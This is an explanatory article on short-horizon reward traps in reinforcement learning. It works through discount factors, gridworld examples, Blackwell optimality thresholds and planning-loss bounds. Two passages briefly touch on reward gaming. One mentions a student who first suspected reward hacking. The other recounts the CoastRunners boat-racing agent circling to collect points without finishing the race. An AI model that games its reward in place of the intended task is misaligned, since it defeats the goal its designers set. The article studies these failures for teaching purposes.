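# Short-horizon reward traps in reinforcement learning: why agents settle for small early rewards

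## What a reward trap is, and two different ways to fall into one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions, receives numbers as rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Game-playing programs and robot controllers learn this way, and large language models do in part. In a reward trap, a small, easily reached reward draws an agent away from a larger reward that takes longer to reach. Agents sometimes settle for the small reward even after millions of steps of practice. At least two different causes can produce this apparent short-sightedness, and a fix for one can be useless against the other.

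### How an agent learns what to do

At each time step the agent observes a *state*, its current situation (a square on a board, for example), and chooses an *action*. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as separate games that each start over. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from a given moment on.

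Most algorithms do not maximise that plain sum. They multiply a reward's weight by a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), for every step of delay. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 6. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* interprets γ = 0.9 as either a one-in-ten chance that the agent leaves the game at any step or a preference for reward now over reward later. A common rule of thumb is that rewards count up to roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. This *effective horizon* is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

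The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the true action values of the best possible policy could take the highest-valued action in every state. In practice, an agent has only estimates, and the action with the highest current estimate is the *greedy action*. An agent that took only greedy actions might never discover that it had underrated an alternative. Many algorithms therefore use *ε-greedy exploration*, taking a uniformly random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action otherwise.

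Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is the usual first algorithm in a course. It keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the error in the old entry, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. If the step ended the episode, the maximum counts as 0.

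The correction uses another estimate, the value of the next state, instead of a completed return. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it makes the value of a distant reward spread slowly. The first time the agent reaches a goal, only the entry for the last move changes. On a later visit, the move before it picks up some of that value, and so on back towards the start. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching the algorithm, describes this gradual backward spread as the most common point of confusion among students.

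### The two-branch example

A minimal trap needs one real decision. For example, an agent has two actions, left and right. Choosing left at the start gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Choosing right ten times in a row gives a reward of 10, but leaving the right branch early gives 0.

Without discounting, going right returns 10 and going left returns 1. With discounting, the reward of 1 keeps its full value because it arrives on the first action, while the reward of 10 arrives on the tenth action and is worth 10γ⁹. If γ = 0.95, that is about 6.3, so right is still much better. If γ = 0.5, it is only about 0.02, so left is better by a factor of about fifty. The ranking flips at a value of γ between these two.

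An agent with γ = 0.95 can still end up going left. If its table starts with all zeros, the first time it tries left, that entry rises above zero and left becomes the greedy action. The entries along the right branch stay at zero until the agent goes right ten times in a row, which a purely random agent does once in 1,024 episodes on average.

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) defined a "greed trap" as a design in which a small initial reward lures the player into an action that puts a later, larger reward out of reach. They built a game around this trap, *DeceptiCoins*, to test existing game-playing programs. The player chooses between two paths that both lead to a win. One has coins close by, and the other has more coins in total. A wall closes behind the player as soon as it enters either path.

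### Traps that last one episode and traps that last for ever

Learning theorists use "trap" in a harsher sense. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent collects and what an optimal policy would have collected. In Kosoy's example, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while taking action b even once leaves the agent permanently in a second state, where the reward is always 0. Swapping the labels a and b creates another environment that the agent cannot tell from the first until it has acted, so no algorithm can be sure of avoiding the bad action in both.

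Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They point out that most guarantees in the field avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because it is periodically reset to the start.

Many reward traps are irreversible only within one episode. The wall in *DeceptiCoins* is final for that game, and going left in the two-branch example is final for that episode, but the next episode begins at the fork with both branches open. With such resets, an agent can recover even from a trap in Kosoy's sense. Kosoy observes that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments end up entering every trap they encounter because they explore at random, and the usual performance measures don't penalize them for it. An agent that goes left once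 loses only 9 points, so an account of reward traps must explain why it still goes left in episode 5,000.

### Objective failure and learning failure

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, supply the formal tools for an answer. They separate the *performance metric*, the standard by which people judge the agent, from the *learning metric*, the quantity the algorithm maximises. The first is typically an undiscounted score over a fixed number of steps, as in a video game, and the second is a discounted sum. The two can have different optimal policies.

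Write F for the performance metric, π* for the best policy by that metric, π_l* for the best policy under the discounted objective, and π for the policy that training actually delivers. The agent's total shortfall then splits in two:

F(π*) − F(π) = [F(π*) − F(π_l*)] + [F(π_l*) − F(π)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains even if training works perfectly, which van Seijen and colleagues call the metric gap. The second bracket is the loss from training that falls short of its target. Van Seijen and colleagues treat the causes of this second loss separately, as optimization effects, and show that the choice of γ can make π_l* harder to find even where the metric gap is zero.

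An agent can fall into a reward trap in two ways. In an *objective failure*, taking the small reward is optimal under the discounted objective used in training, but not under the return by which people judge the agent. In a *learning failure*, pursuing the larger reward is optimal under the discounted objective, but training still ends with the agent taking the smaller one.

Two agents that both settle on left in the two-branch example each fall 9 points short. If the first has γ = 0.5, its whole shortfall is in the first bracket, and more exploration or longer training would only reinforce its choice of left. If the second has γ = 0.95, all 9 points are in the second bracket. Under its objective, right already scores much higher than left, so the problem must be in how it learns.

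These two agents behave identically, so observation alone can't tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires working out the optimal policy for the discounted objective and comparing it with what the agent does. For a small environment with known rules, value iteration gives the answer to any precision by repeatedly recomputing the value of every state from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing.

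### One gridworld, two diagnoses

Jueng ran this comparison on a grid of five squares by five. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and the goal, eight moves away in the bottom-right corner, pays 10. Two squares are pits, which also end the episode, and two are walls. Every move that does not end the episode costs 0.1. With γ = 0.95, the best route to the goal is worth

10γ⁷ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

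Q-learning works well in the default version, where a pit gives a reward of −10. After 50,000 episodes with a shrinking learning rate, the greedy action was an optimal action in 98.5% of states, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the results that follow.

Jueng then changed the pit reward from −10 to +5. The nearest pit is four moves from the start, so going there is worth

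5γ³ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) = 4.29 − 0.29 = 4.00

The goal is still worth 6.38, and value iteration confirms that the optimal policy goes there. But after 600 training episodes with ε = 0.3, the agents went to the pit in all ten seeds. Every training episode had also ended in a pit. Jueng explains that the pit is closer and ends the episode before the agent can discover the goal. If no episode reached the goal, the table held no information about the +10 for the agent to act on. This is a learning failure, but it is easy to misdiagnose, and Jueng admits to having first mistaken it for reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly written reward.

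How much would a pit have to pay before heading for it became the right choice? Both routes cost 0.1 on each of the first three moves, so those costs cancel. On the fourth move the pit route collects its reward, R. The goal route pays 0.1 on moves four to seven and collects 10 on move eight. Counting delay from the fourth move, the pit is better when

R > 10γ⁴ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774

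which matches the threshold Jueng found by numerical search. A pit reward of +20 is far above it. With that setting the start is worth 16.86, the optimal policy walks into the nearest pit, and Q-learning learned to do the same in all ten seeds. The agents behave just as they did at +5, but now they have solved the problem they were set, and the mistake belongs to whoever typed in the 20.

Jueng calls the +20 case reward misspecification. It is similar to objective failure in a reward trap, but not quite the same, because 20 is the larger reward as well as the nearer one. Discounting is not the cause, since without it the pit route returns 19.7 and the goal route 9.3.

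Discounting itself creates the trap only in a narrower band, when the pit reward R is between 7.774 and 9.6. In this band, the pit route has the higher discounted return, but the goal route has the higher undiscounted return. The upper limit is 9.6 because the undiscounted return is R − 0.3 for the pit route and 9.3 for the goal route. At R = 8.5, the pit route returns 7.00 against the goal route's 6.38 with discounting, and 8.2 against 9.3 without. Jueng's two cases lie on either side of this band. An agent that headed for the pit at R = 8.5 would be an objective failure in the strict sense, but its behaviour would look the same as that of the agents at R = 5.

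### Diagnosis in larger tasks

Value iteration needs an environment small enough to tabulate. In a larger one, an upper bound on the small reward's total value is sometimes enough. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained neural networks on a task where the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, returning to the start after each misstep. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1, an episode lasts at most 128 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.995.

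In one variant, they added a distractor reward of about 0.0008 for each step back onto a tile the agent had already visited. Collected at every step forever, it would be worth 0.16, while the reward of 1 is worth 0.53 even if it arrives on the last permitted step. Once the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, two of the network designs reached the end in 55% and 62% of episodes with the distractor in place. Even 55% of 0.53 is 0.29, well above 0.16, so collecting the distractor reward cannot have been the best available policy for those two designs. Yet without the bonus, they succeeded in only 7% and 2% of episodes with the distractor, compared with 16% and 17% without it. These modern networks had therefore failed to learn a better available policy after 20 million steps of training.

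A small, avoidable penalty reduced success even more. When Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path, every network design without a bonus ended with zero successes. The agents stayed on squares already proven safe until time ran out.

Other cases are harder to classify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a neural-network version of Q-learning to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions. The agent got stuck choosing a population size of 1 every time. The researchers suspected that it explored too little and also that its horizon was too short, since γ = 0.99 covers about 100 steps and a good run on a problem of size 100 takes about 150.

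Both remedies worked. Relative to problem size, the expected running time of the best policy found fell from 6.44 to 5.50 when Nguyen and colleagues removed discounting, and to 5.44 when they kept γ = 0.99 and subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration. The optimum is 5.31. Subtracting a constant at every step also penalizes long episodes more than short ones, so it changes the objective where episodes vary in length. The second result therefore doesn't establish whether the original objective at γ = 0.99 was sound and poor exploration was the only problem. To find out, they would need the optimal policy at γ = 0.99 for the original reward.

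## When the discount factor makes the small reward optimal

A discount factor below a certain threshold produces an objective failure. In simple problems, we can calculate this threshold from the sizes of the rewards and the delay between them.

### One early reward against one later reward

Suppose an agent can take a reward r now or a larger reward R after K further steps, but not both. The later reward has a discounted value of γᴷR, so taking the small one is optimal exactly when

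γᴷR < r, or γ < (r/R)^(1/K)

In the two-branch example, r is 1, R is 10 and K is 9, because the large reward arrives nine steps later than the small one. The threshold discount factor is 0.1^(1/9), or about 0.774. Going left is an objective failure below that value and a learning failure above it.

The same inequality gives the longest delay that a larger reward can survive:

K = ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

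At γ = 0.99, a reward ten times as large as the early one has the higher discounted value if it arrives up to about 229 steps later. For a reward a hundred times as large, the limit is about 458 steps. When γ is close to 1, this maximum delay is roughly ln(R/r) times the effective horizon. Rewards beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps can therefore still be worth waiting for, but the size they need grows exponentially with the delay. At a delay of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a reward must be about 23,000 times as large as the early one.

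When the threshold is close to 1, an agent that takes the early reward may lose a little or a lot. The threshold is about 0.999 both for a choice between 1 now and 1.01 ten steps later and for a choice between 1 now and 10 after 2,300 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes the early reward in both cases, losing 0.01 points in the first and 9 in the second. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards, the state transitions, and the interaction between them that limit how much an agent can lose by planning over too short a horizon.

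### Rewards that repeat

Many tasks offer a choice between habits instead of a single choice between prizes. Suppose the agent can collect r at every step, or follow a longer cycle that pays R at the end of every K steps. Over an endless run, the two streams are worth

r / (1−γ) and Rγᴷ⁻¹ / (1−γᴷ)

The small reward is optimal when the first value is larger. Rearranging gives

r (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹) > Rγᴷ⁻¹

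which compares what the two habits collect during one long cycle.

If the short cycle gives a reward of r = 1 every step and the long cycle gives R = 40 at the end of every K = 20 steps, the long cycle averages 2 per step, twice as much as the short cycle. The short cycle is still optimal when γ is below about 0.937. At γ = 0.9, the short cycle has a value of 10 and the long cycle about 6.2. At γ = 0.99, the short cycle has a value of 100 and the long cycle about 181.

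As γ approaches 1, the inequality becomes rK > R, so a high discount factor favours the long cycle only if that cycle yields more reward per step. With R = 15 instead of 40, collecting 1 at every step would be the better policy at every discount factor, even though 15 is a much larger reward than 1.

The two-branch example sits exactly on this boundary if episodes follow one another without a pause and discounting continues across them. Going left then gives a reward of 1 at every step, while going right gives 10 every ten steps. The average reward per step is the same, but left has the higher discounted value at every γ below 1. Going right is better in the example only because performance is measured by reward per episode. If it were measured by reward per step, the small reward would not be a trap.

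*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) analyses a version in which both rewards last forever. The agent can stay put and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Both discounted returns contain the factor 1/(1−γ), which cancels, so staying is optimal exactly when ε > γᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the threshold for γ is about 0.995. An agent with γ = 0.99 would therefore stay put and forgo 99% of the available reward per step forever.

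In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles collecting rewards and never finished the race. OpenAI attributed this well-known failure to a faulty reward function, but Denis argues that the discount factor could have been too low. That explanation works only if finishing the race would have yielded more total reward than circling, and Denis does not calculate either total.

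### Two forks, and an early reward worth taking

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses two small forks to motivate the design of an agent that mixes value estimates made with several discount factors. In both forks, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately.

In the *trap-jackpot fork*, the right branch pays 200 after four further steps, so its value is 200γ⁴. This exceeds the small reward of 10 when γ is above (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.473. Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, but they calculated values only at intervals of 0.1, and at 0.5 the right branch is already worth 12.5.

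In the *hazard fork*, the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², and setting this equal to 10 gives a quadratic equation:

γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, so γ = (1 ± √0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.276 or 0.724

The preference therefore reverses twice. Left is optimal below 0.276, right is optimal between the two values, and left is optimal again above 0.724.

| γ | Left branch, either fork | Right branch, trap-jackpot fork | Right branch, hazard fork |
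|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 131.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 0 |

Consider an agent that can go left for a reward of 10 or right for a reward of 50, followed one step later by a penalty of 50. At low γ, the 50 is discounted to less than 10, so the agent goes left. At intermediate γ, the 50 keeps more of its value and the penalty is discounted noticeably more than the 50, so the agent goes right. At high γ, the penalty almost cancels the 50, and the agent goes left again. Without discounting, left returns 10 and right returns 0, so the early reward is the correct choice. An agent that takes it at γ = 0.9 has therefore not fallen into a trap. At γ = 0.5 the agent goes right, which lowers its undiscounted return by 10.

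Raising γ as a partial fix is therefore risky. In the hazard fork, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 replaces the better policy with the worse one. Only a γ above the highest value at which the optimal policy switches reliably gives the policy with the best long-run reward.

The step-by-step differences between two branches' rewards show whether such a double reversal is possible. Subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right branch's gives −10, 0, 0, 0, 200 for the trap-jackpot fork, which changes sign once, and −10, 50, −50 for the hazard fork, which changes sign twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, the two branches can have equal value at no more positive values of γ than there are sign changes. If one branch gives less reward early on and at least as much at every later step, there can be at most one threshold.

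A low discount factor (γ) can also favour a slower route. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) calculates optimal paths through a windy gridworld with a cliff. At low γ, the optimal path was longer and safer, keeping away from the edge, and it became shorter as γ rose. A likely reason is that heavy discounting reduces the value of reaching the distant goal more than it reduces the weight of the nearby risk of falling.

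Samiei and colleagues describe a variant of the trap-jackpot fork in which the agent can collect both rewards, because the episode continues until it has collected everything. Picking up the small reward on the way is efficient if the jackpot stays available, since it saves a second trip. But if the jackpot disappears after a time limit, the agent has to go there first. The small reward has the same position and value in both cases, and it becomes a trap only when collecting it makes the agent miss the jackpot.

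### A high enough discount factor for every finite problem

Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which the choice no longer changes, although defining it takes some care.

One way to remove discounting is to judge a policy by its *average reward*, the limit of

(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T) / (T + 1)

in expectation, as the number of steps grows without end. A policy is *average-optimal* if no other policy has a higher average from any starting state. This criterion handles the repeated rewards above correctly, since 2 per step beats 1 per step. But it ignores everything the agent collects in a limited time. If the two-branch example runs only once and pays nothing afterwards, going left and going right both have an average reward of zero, and both are average-optimal.

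*Blackwell optimality*, which goes back to a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell, requires a policy to have the highest discounted value from every state for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, but the reverse does not hold. In the two-branch example, only going right is Blackwell-optimal.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor*, γ_bw, as the smallest threshold above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is about 0.774 in the two-branch example, 0.473 in the trap-jackpot fork and 0.724 in the hazard fork.

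The definition of the Blackwell discount factor has to cover every optimal policy at a given γ, not just one good policy. In one example, an action that gives an immediate reward of 1 is Blackwell-optimal and is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards. At exactly γ = 0.75, a different action ties with it, so an algorithm could return either, even though the other action's undiscounted return is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, not 0.5.

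The proof that γ_bw is below 1 rests on the form of the value function. For a fixed policy, let v be the list of values of all states, r the list of expected immediate rewards and P the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The values satisfy

v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a rational function of γ, which means one polynomial divided by another. The difference between two policies' values is also a rational function. Unless it is zero everywhere, it can equal zero at only finitely many values of γ.

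Some optimal policy is always deterministic, meaning that it assigns one fixed action to each state. There are finitely many deterministic policies and finitely many states at which to compare them, so the whole problem has finitely many crossing points. The largest crossing point below 1 is an upper limit on γ_bw, and above it the ranking of policies at each state stays the same. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the result as a division of the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

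As the discount factor varies, the preference between two policies can reverse only finitely many times, but Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that it can reverse any even number of times, at any chosen discount factors. In their construction, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a chain of later rewards, which are set so that the chain's value equals 1 at those discount factors. The hazard fork is a simple case with two reversals.

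### Why no single discount factor works for all problems

Each finite problem has its own threshold below 1, but no γ below 1 exceeds all of these thresholds, because moving the larger reward far enough away makes the small one optimal. At γ = 0.9999, the small reward becomes optimal when a reward ten times larger arrives more than about 23,000 steps after it.

Denis proves a stronger version for the problem with two everlasting rewards. A designer who knows the sizes of both rewards and the distance between them can calculate a safe discount factor. Any two of these three values are not enough, because every γ fails on some problem that matches the two known values. If the distance is unknown, it may be too long for the chosen γ. If one of the rewards is unknown, the two may be nearly equal, which also pushes the threshold for γ towards 1.

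A designer with a fixed, finite list of problems can use one discount factor for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the largest of the problems' thresholds is below 1, and any discount factor above it works for the whole list. The designer still has to know that largest threshold.

In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, the best effective horizon varied widely between modest gridworlds. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best when an agent had to collect 40 scattered items. When it had to reach one goal worth 40 while avoiding lava, the best horizons were between 32 and 512 steps. In a task with a disappearing jackpot and small rewards in four rooms, the best horizon was 128 steps. Because these results come from training, they reflect both the effect of γ on the optimal policy and its effect on how well the agents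 learned.

Setting γ just above the threshold may not help in practice, because the two policies have equal value at the threshold and almost equal value slightly above it. Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm guaranteed with high probability to end up within a chosen tolerance of the optimal value. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold of about 0.847 and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs learned to take the small reward, after an average of 26 billion steps. With γ = 0.85, all five learned to take the large one, after about 100 billion steps. The second set of runs had a looser tolerance of 0.1, which should have made mistakes more likely, so the wider gap in value probably explains their success.

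Under the definitions used here, the runs that settled for the small reward were learning failures. But the discount factor contributed by making the discounted value of settling for the small reward nearly equal to the optimal value. Denis's guarantee still held, because a policy can come within 0.05 of the optimal discounted value and still be far from optimal in average reward.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

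A designer who doesn't know the threshold could use an upper bound that holds for every problem of a given size. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest such bounds so far. Its theorems cover two-player games in which one player controls each state, including single-agent problems as a special case.

Three whole numbers describe a problem: n is the number of states, W is the largest absolute value of any reward, and M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities. The rewards must be whole numbers. If every probability is a multiple of one tenth, M is 10, and if every action has only one possible outcome, M is 1.

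The bounds are easiest to read in terms of h = γ_bw/(1−γ_bw), which is the effective horizon at the threshold minus one step. For problems with random transitions, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that

h ≤ 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the half brackets mean rounding down. They also prove that for every n of at least 2, and for every M and W, some problem has

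h ≥ (2W−1) · Mⁿ⁻¹

With ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the lower bound is a billion steps and the upper bound is about 1.85 trillion. The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ appears in both bounds, so it is unavoidable. Nobody knows whether the remaining factor in the upper bound, which roughly doubles with each added state, is necessary.

The figure of a billion comes from a problem in which the agent can either wait at the start for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to attempt a ladder of nine rungs. It climbs each rung with probability one tenth, and any failure sends it back to the start. At the top, it receives 1 at every step from then on. An attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values about a billion steps of future reward. Climbing has an average reward of 1 and waiting has an average of 0, so the agent needs this long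 a horizon even to choose an average-optimal policy.

Deterministic problems, in which every action has one certain outcome, are much milder. Setting M to 1 in the general upper bound gives at most 1,848 steps for ten states and rewards between −1 and 1. For larger problems with W held fixed, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that h grows no faster than

exp(C₁ · √n · log n)

and that for infinitely many values of n, some deterministic problem has

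h > W · exp(C₂ · (n log n)^(1/3))

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two. It grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of states, but faster than any fixed power of it.

Average optimality needs far less patience in the deterministic case. With at least five states, any discount factor for which γ/(1−γ) exceeds

4W · C(n+1, 3)

makes every discounted-optimal policy average-optimal. For 100 states and rewards of up to 10, that is about 6.7 million steps. It grows only with the cube of the number of states, but it offers no protection against a trap that costs the agent a one-off reward, because the average ignores such losses.

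These are all worst cases, and the deterministic ones depend on finely balanced rewards. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) analyzes the worst possible choice of rewards after a little random noise is added to each. It bounds the expected value of 1/(1−γ_bw), capped at the number of possible strategies, by a polynomial in the size of the game and the noise parameters. A little noise in the rewards therefore makes extreme thresholds unlikely in deterministic problems. The result does not extend to problems with random transitions, such as the ladder.

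Even when the threshold is known, setting γ above it can be impractical. Allamigeon and colleagues note that for some algorithms that learn without a model of the environment, the resources required grow with the cube of 1/(1−γ). Practitioners' other reasons for not raising γ concern learning more than the objective.

### The horizon counts decisions, not seconds

A discount factor applies once per decision, so the horizon it sets in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At 60 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions, or about 1.7 seconds. At 15 decisions a second, the same horizon lasts about 6.7 seconds. To look a minute ahead at 60 decisions a second, an agent needs γ ≈ 0.9997.

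Changing the decision rate can create a trap without changing the task. Suppose a robot can collect 1 now or 10 in five seconds, with γ = 0.99. At 20 decisions a second, the delay is 100 steps and the larger reward is worth 3.7 after discounting. At 100 decisions a second, the delay is 500 steps and the same reward is worth 0.07. Above about 46 decisions a second, the smaller reward is worth more.

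Adjusting γ along with the decision rate fixes this part of the problem. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) scales the discount factor so that the horizon stays constant in physical time. If each decision lasts a fraction f of its previous duration, the new discount factor is γᶠ. Going from 20 to 100 decisions a second changes 0.99 to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, and restores the discounted value of the five-second reward to 3.7. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies the same principle to a rotating detonation engine, setting 1/(1−γ) equal to the desired time window divided by the length of a step.

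This adjustment keeps the objective the same, but learning can still become harder. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) trained agents to balance a pendulum upright within ten seconds, at 20, 100 and 500 decisions a second. It rescaled γ from 0.99 to 0.998 and 0.9996 to keep the horizon at five seconds, but performance still deteriorated at the higher rates. The paper attributes this to noisier estimates of how to improve the policy, since an episode contains up to 5,000 decisions instead of 200.

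Ravi (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Across Timescales*, offers a related explanation for methods that learn action values. When each action lasts only a few milliseconds, one wrong choice makes almost no difference, so the values of all actions in a state move closer together until the agent can no longer rank them correctly. Ravi found this effect whichever kind of function the agents used to store their estimates, and contrasts these methods with conventional control algorithms, which usually improve when they act more often.

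The best decision rate is usually a compromise. In *RoboPianist* (2023), a piano-playing task for simulated robot hands, 20 decisions a second worked best. At 10 a second the timing of the notes was too coarse, and at 100 a second the score fell drastically. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), most controllers did worse when the researchers lowered the rate from 31.25 to about 7.8 decisions a second. Acting more often limits the damage from any one bad decision but makes it harder to tell which decision earned the reward.

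There is also evidence that the deterioration can be avoided. Standard guarantees for systems that move continuously under random disturbances can weaken as the time step shrinks, because the agent makes more decisions in the same physical time. In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) prove that, under conditions on the system's stability and smoothness, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, with constants that do not depend on the length of the time step.

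## Why discount factors are kept low, and what happens when they are raised

A low discount factor, γ, can make the small reward optimal. The obvious remedy is to raise γ until the effective horizon covers the whole task, but a high γ also gives more weight to predictions about the distant future, and so to the errors in those predictions. According to *AdaGamma* (2026), which proposes discount factors that vary from state to state, most deep reinforcement learning methods (those that use neural networks) still use one fixed γ, whose value affects both the variance of training and the horizon.

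### The planning-loss bound

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) formalized this trade-off for an agent that learns a model of its environment. The agent tries every action n times in every state and records how often each next state follows. It then uses a discount factor γ to compute the policy that would be optimal if those frequencies were the true probabilities. The policy's value is measured in the true environment with a discount factor γ_eval, which is part of the problem and is at least as high as γ. The *planning loss* is the largest gap, across all states, between this value and the value of the best policy.

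Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that the agent knows them exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max / (1−γ)²) · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π_γ| / δ) / 2n )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

The first term bounds the loss from looking ahead too little. Its fraction equals 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the difference is 100 − 10 = 90, so the term allows a loss of up to 90 times the maximum reward. The term falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval, but more data does not reduce it because it does not depend on n.

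The second term covers errors in the learned model and contains the factor 1/(1−γ)². One 1/(1−γ) arises because values can be as large as R_max/(1−γ), so a wrong probability can distort the estimated value more when γ is high. The other arises because the agent relies on the wrong probabilities at every later step within its horizon, so the errors add up. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1−γ)² by 100. Since the term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, the agent would need about 10,000 times as much data to offset the increase.

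### Why fewer policies can be optimal at a low γ

Jiang and colleagues define |Π_γ| as the number of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so unless two actions tie, the same policy is optimal whatever the transitions are. In the two-branch example, an agent with γ = 0 would go left even if its model of the right branch were completely wrong.

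As γ rises, policies join the set and none leave it. The proof takes a policy that is optimal at γ and builds a slower version of the same world. At each step, the agent stays where it is with probability

α = (1 − γ/γ′) / (1 − γ)

and otherwise moves as before. In the slower world, the higher discount factor γ′ ranks all policies exactly as γ ranked them in the original. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is about 0.91. The agent then moves once every 11 steps on average, which offsets its longer horizon.

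When γ is near 1, a large share of all policies can be optimal, depending on how actions move the agent between states. Suppose one state offers the highest reward, another offers less, and the agent stays forever in whichever of the two it reaches first. Any policy for the remaining states is optimal at a high enough γ if its chosen actions all lead to the better state and all other actions lead to the worse one. This construction fixes the action only in the two states where the agent stays, so it covers |A|^(|S|−2) policies. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 out of 1,024.

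A planner selects the policy that looks best in its model. The more policies it chooses from, the more likely it is to select one that looks best only because of sampling errors. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in supervised learning, where a flexible model fits the noise in its training data.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how fast the number of optimal policies grows with the discount factor γ. They generated random transition probabilities for problems with ten states and two actions, and found roughly 11e^γ − 10 distinct optimal policies, which is 1 at γ = 0 and about 20 at γ = 0.99. Random sampling will miss contrived worlds like the one in the proof, so 20 is closer to a typical count than to the maximum.

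The same work shows how loose the bound is. For these problems, the bound is smallest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at γ = γ_eval with more than 900,000, but actual planners benefit from a longer horizon with far less data than the bound implies.

### How the best γ grows with the amount of data

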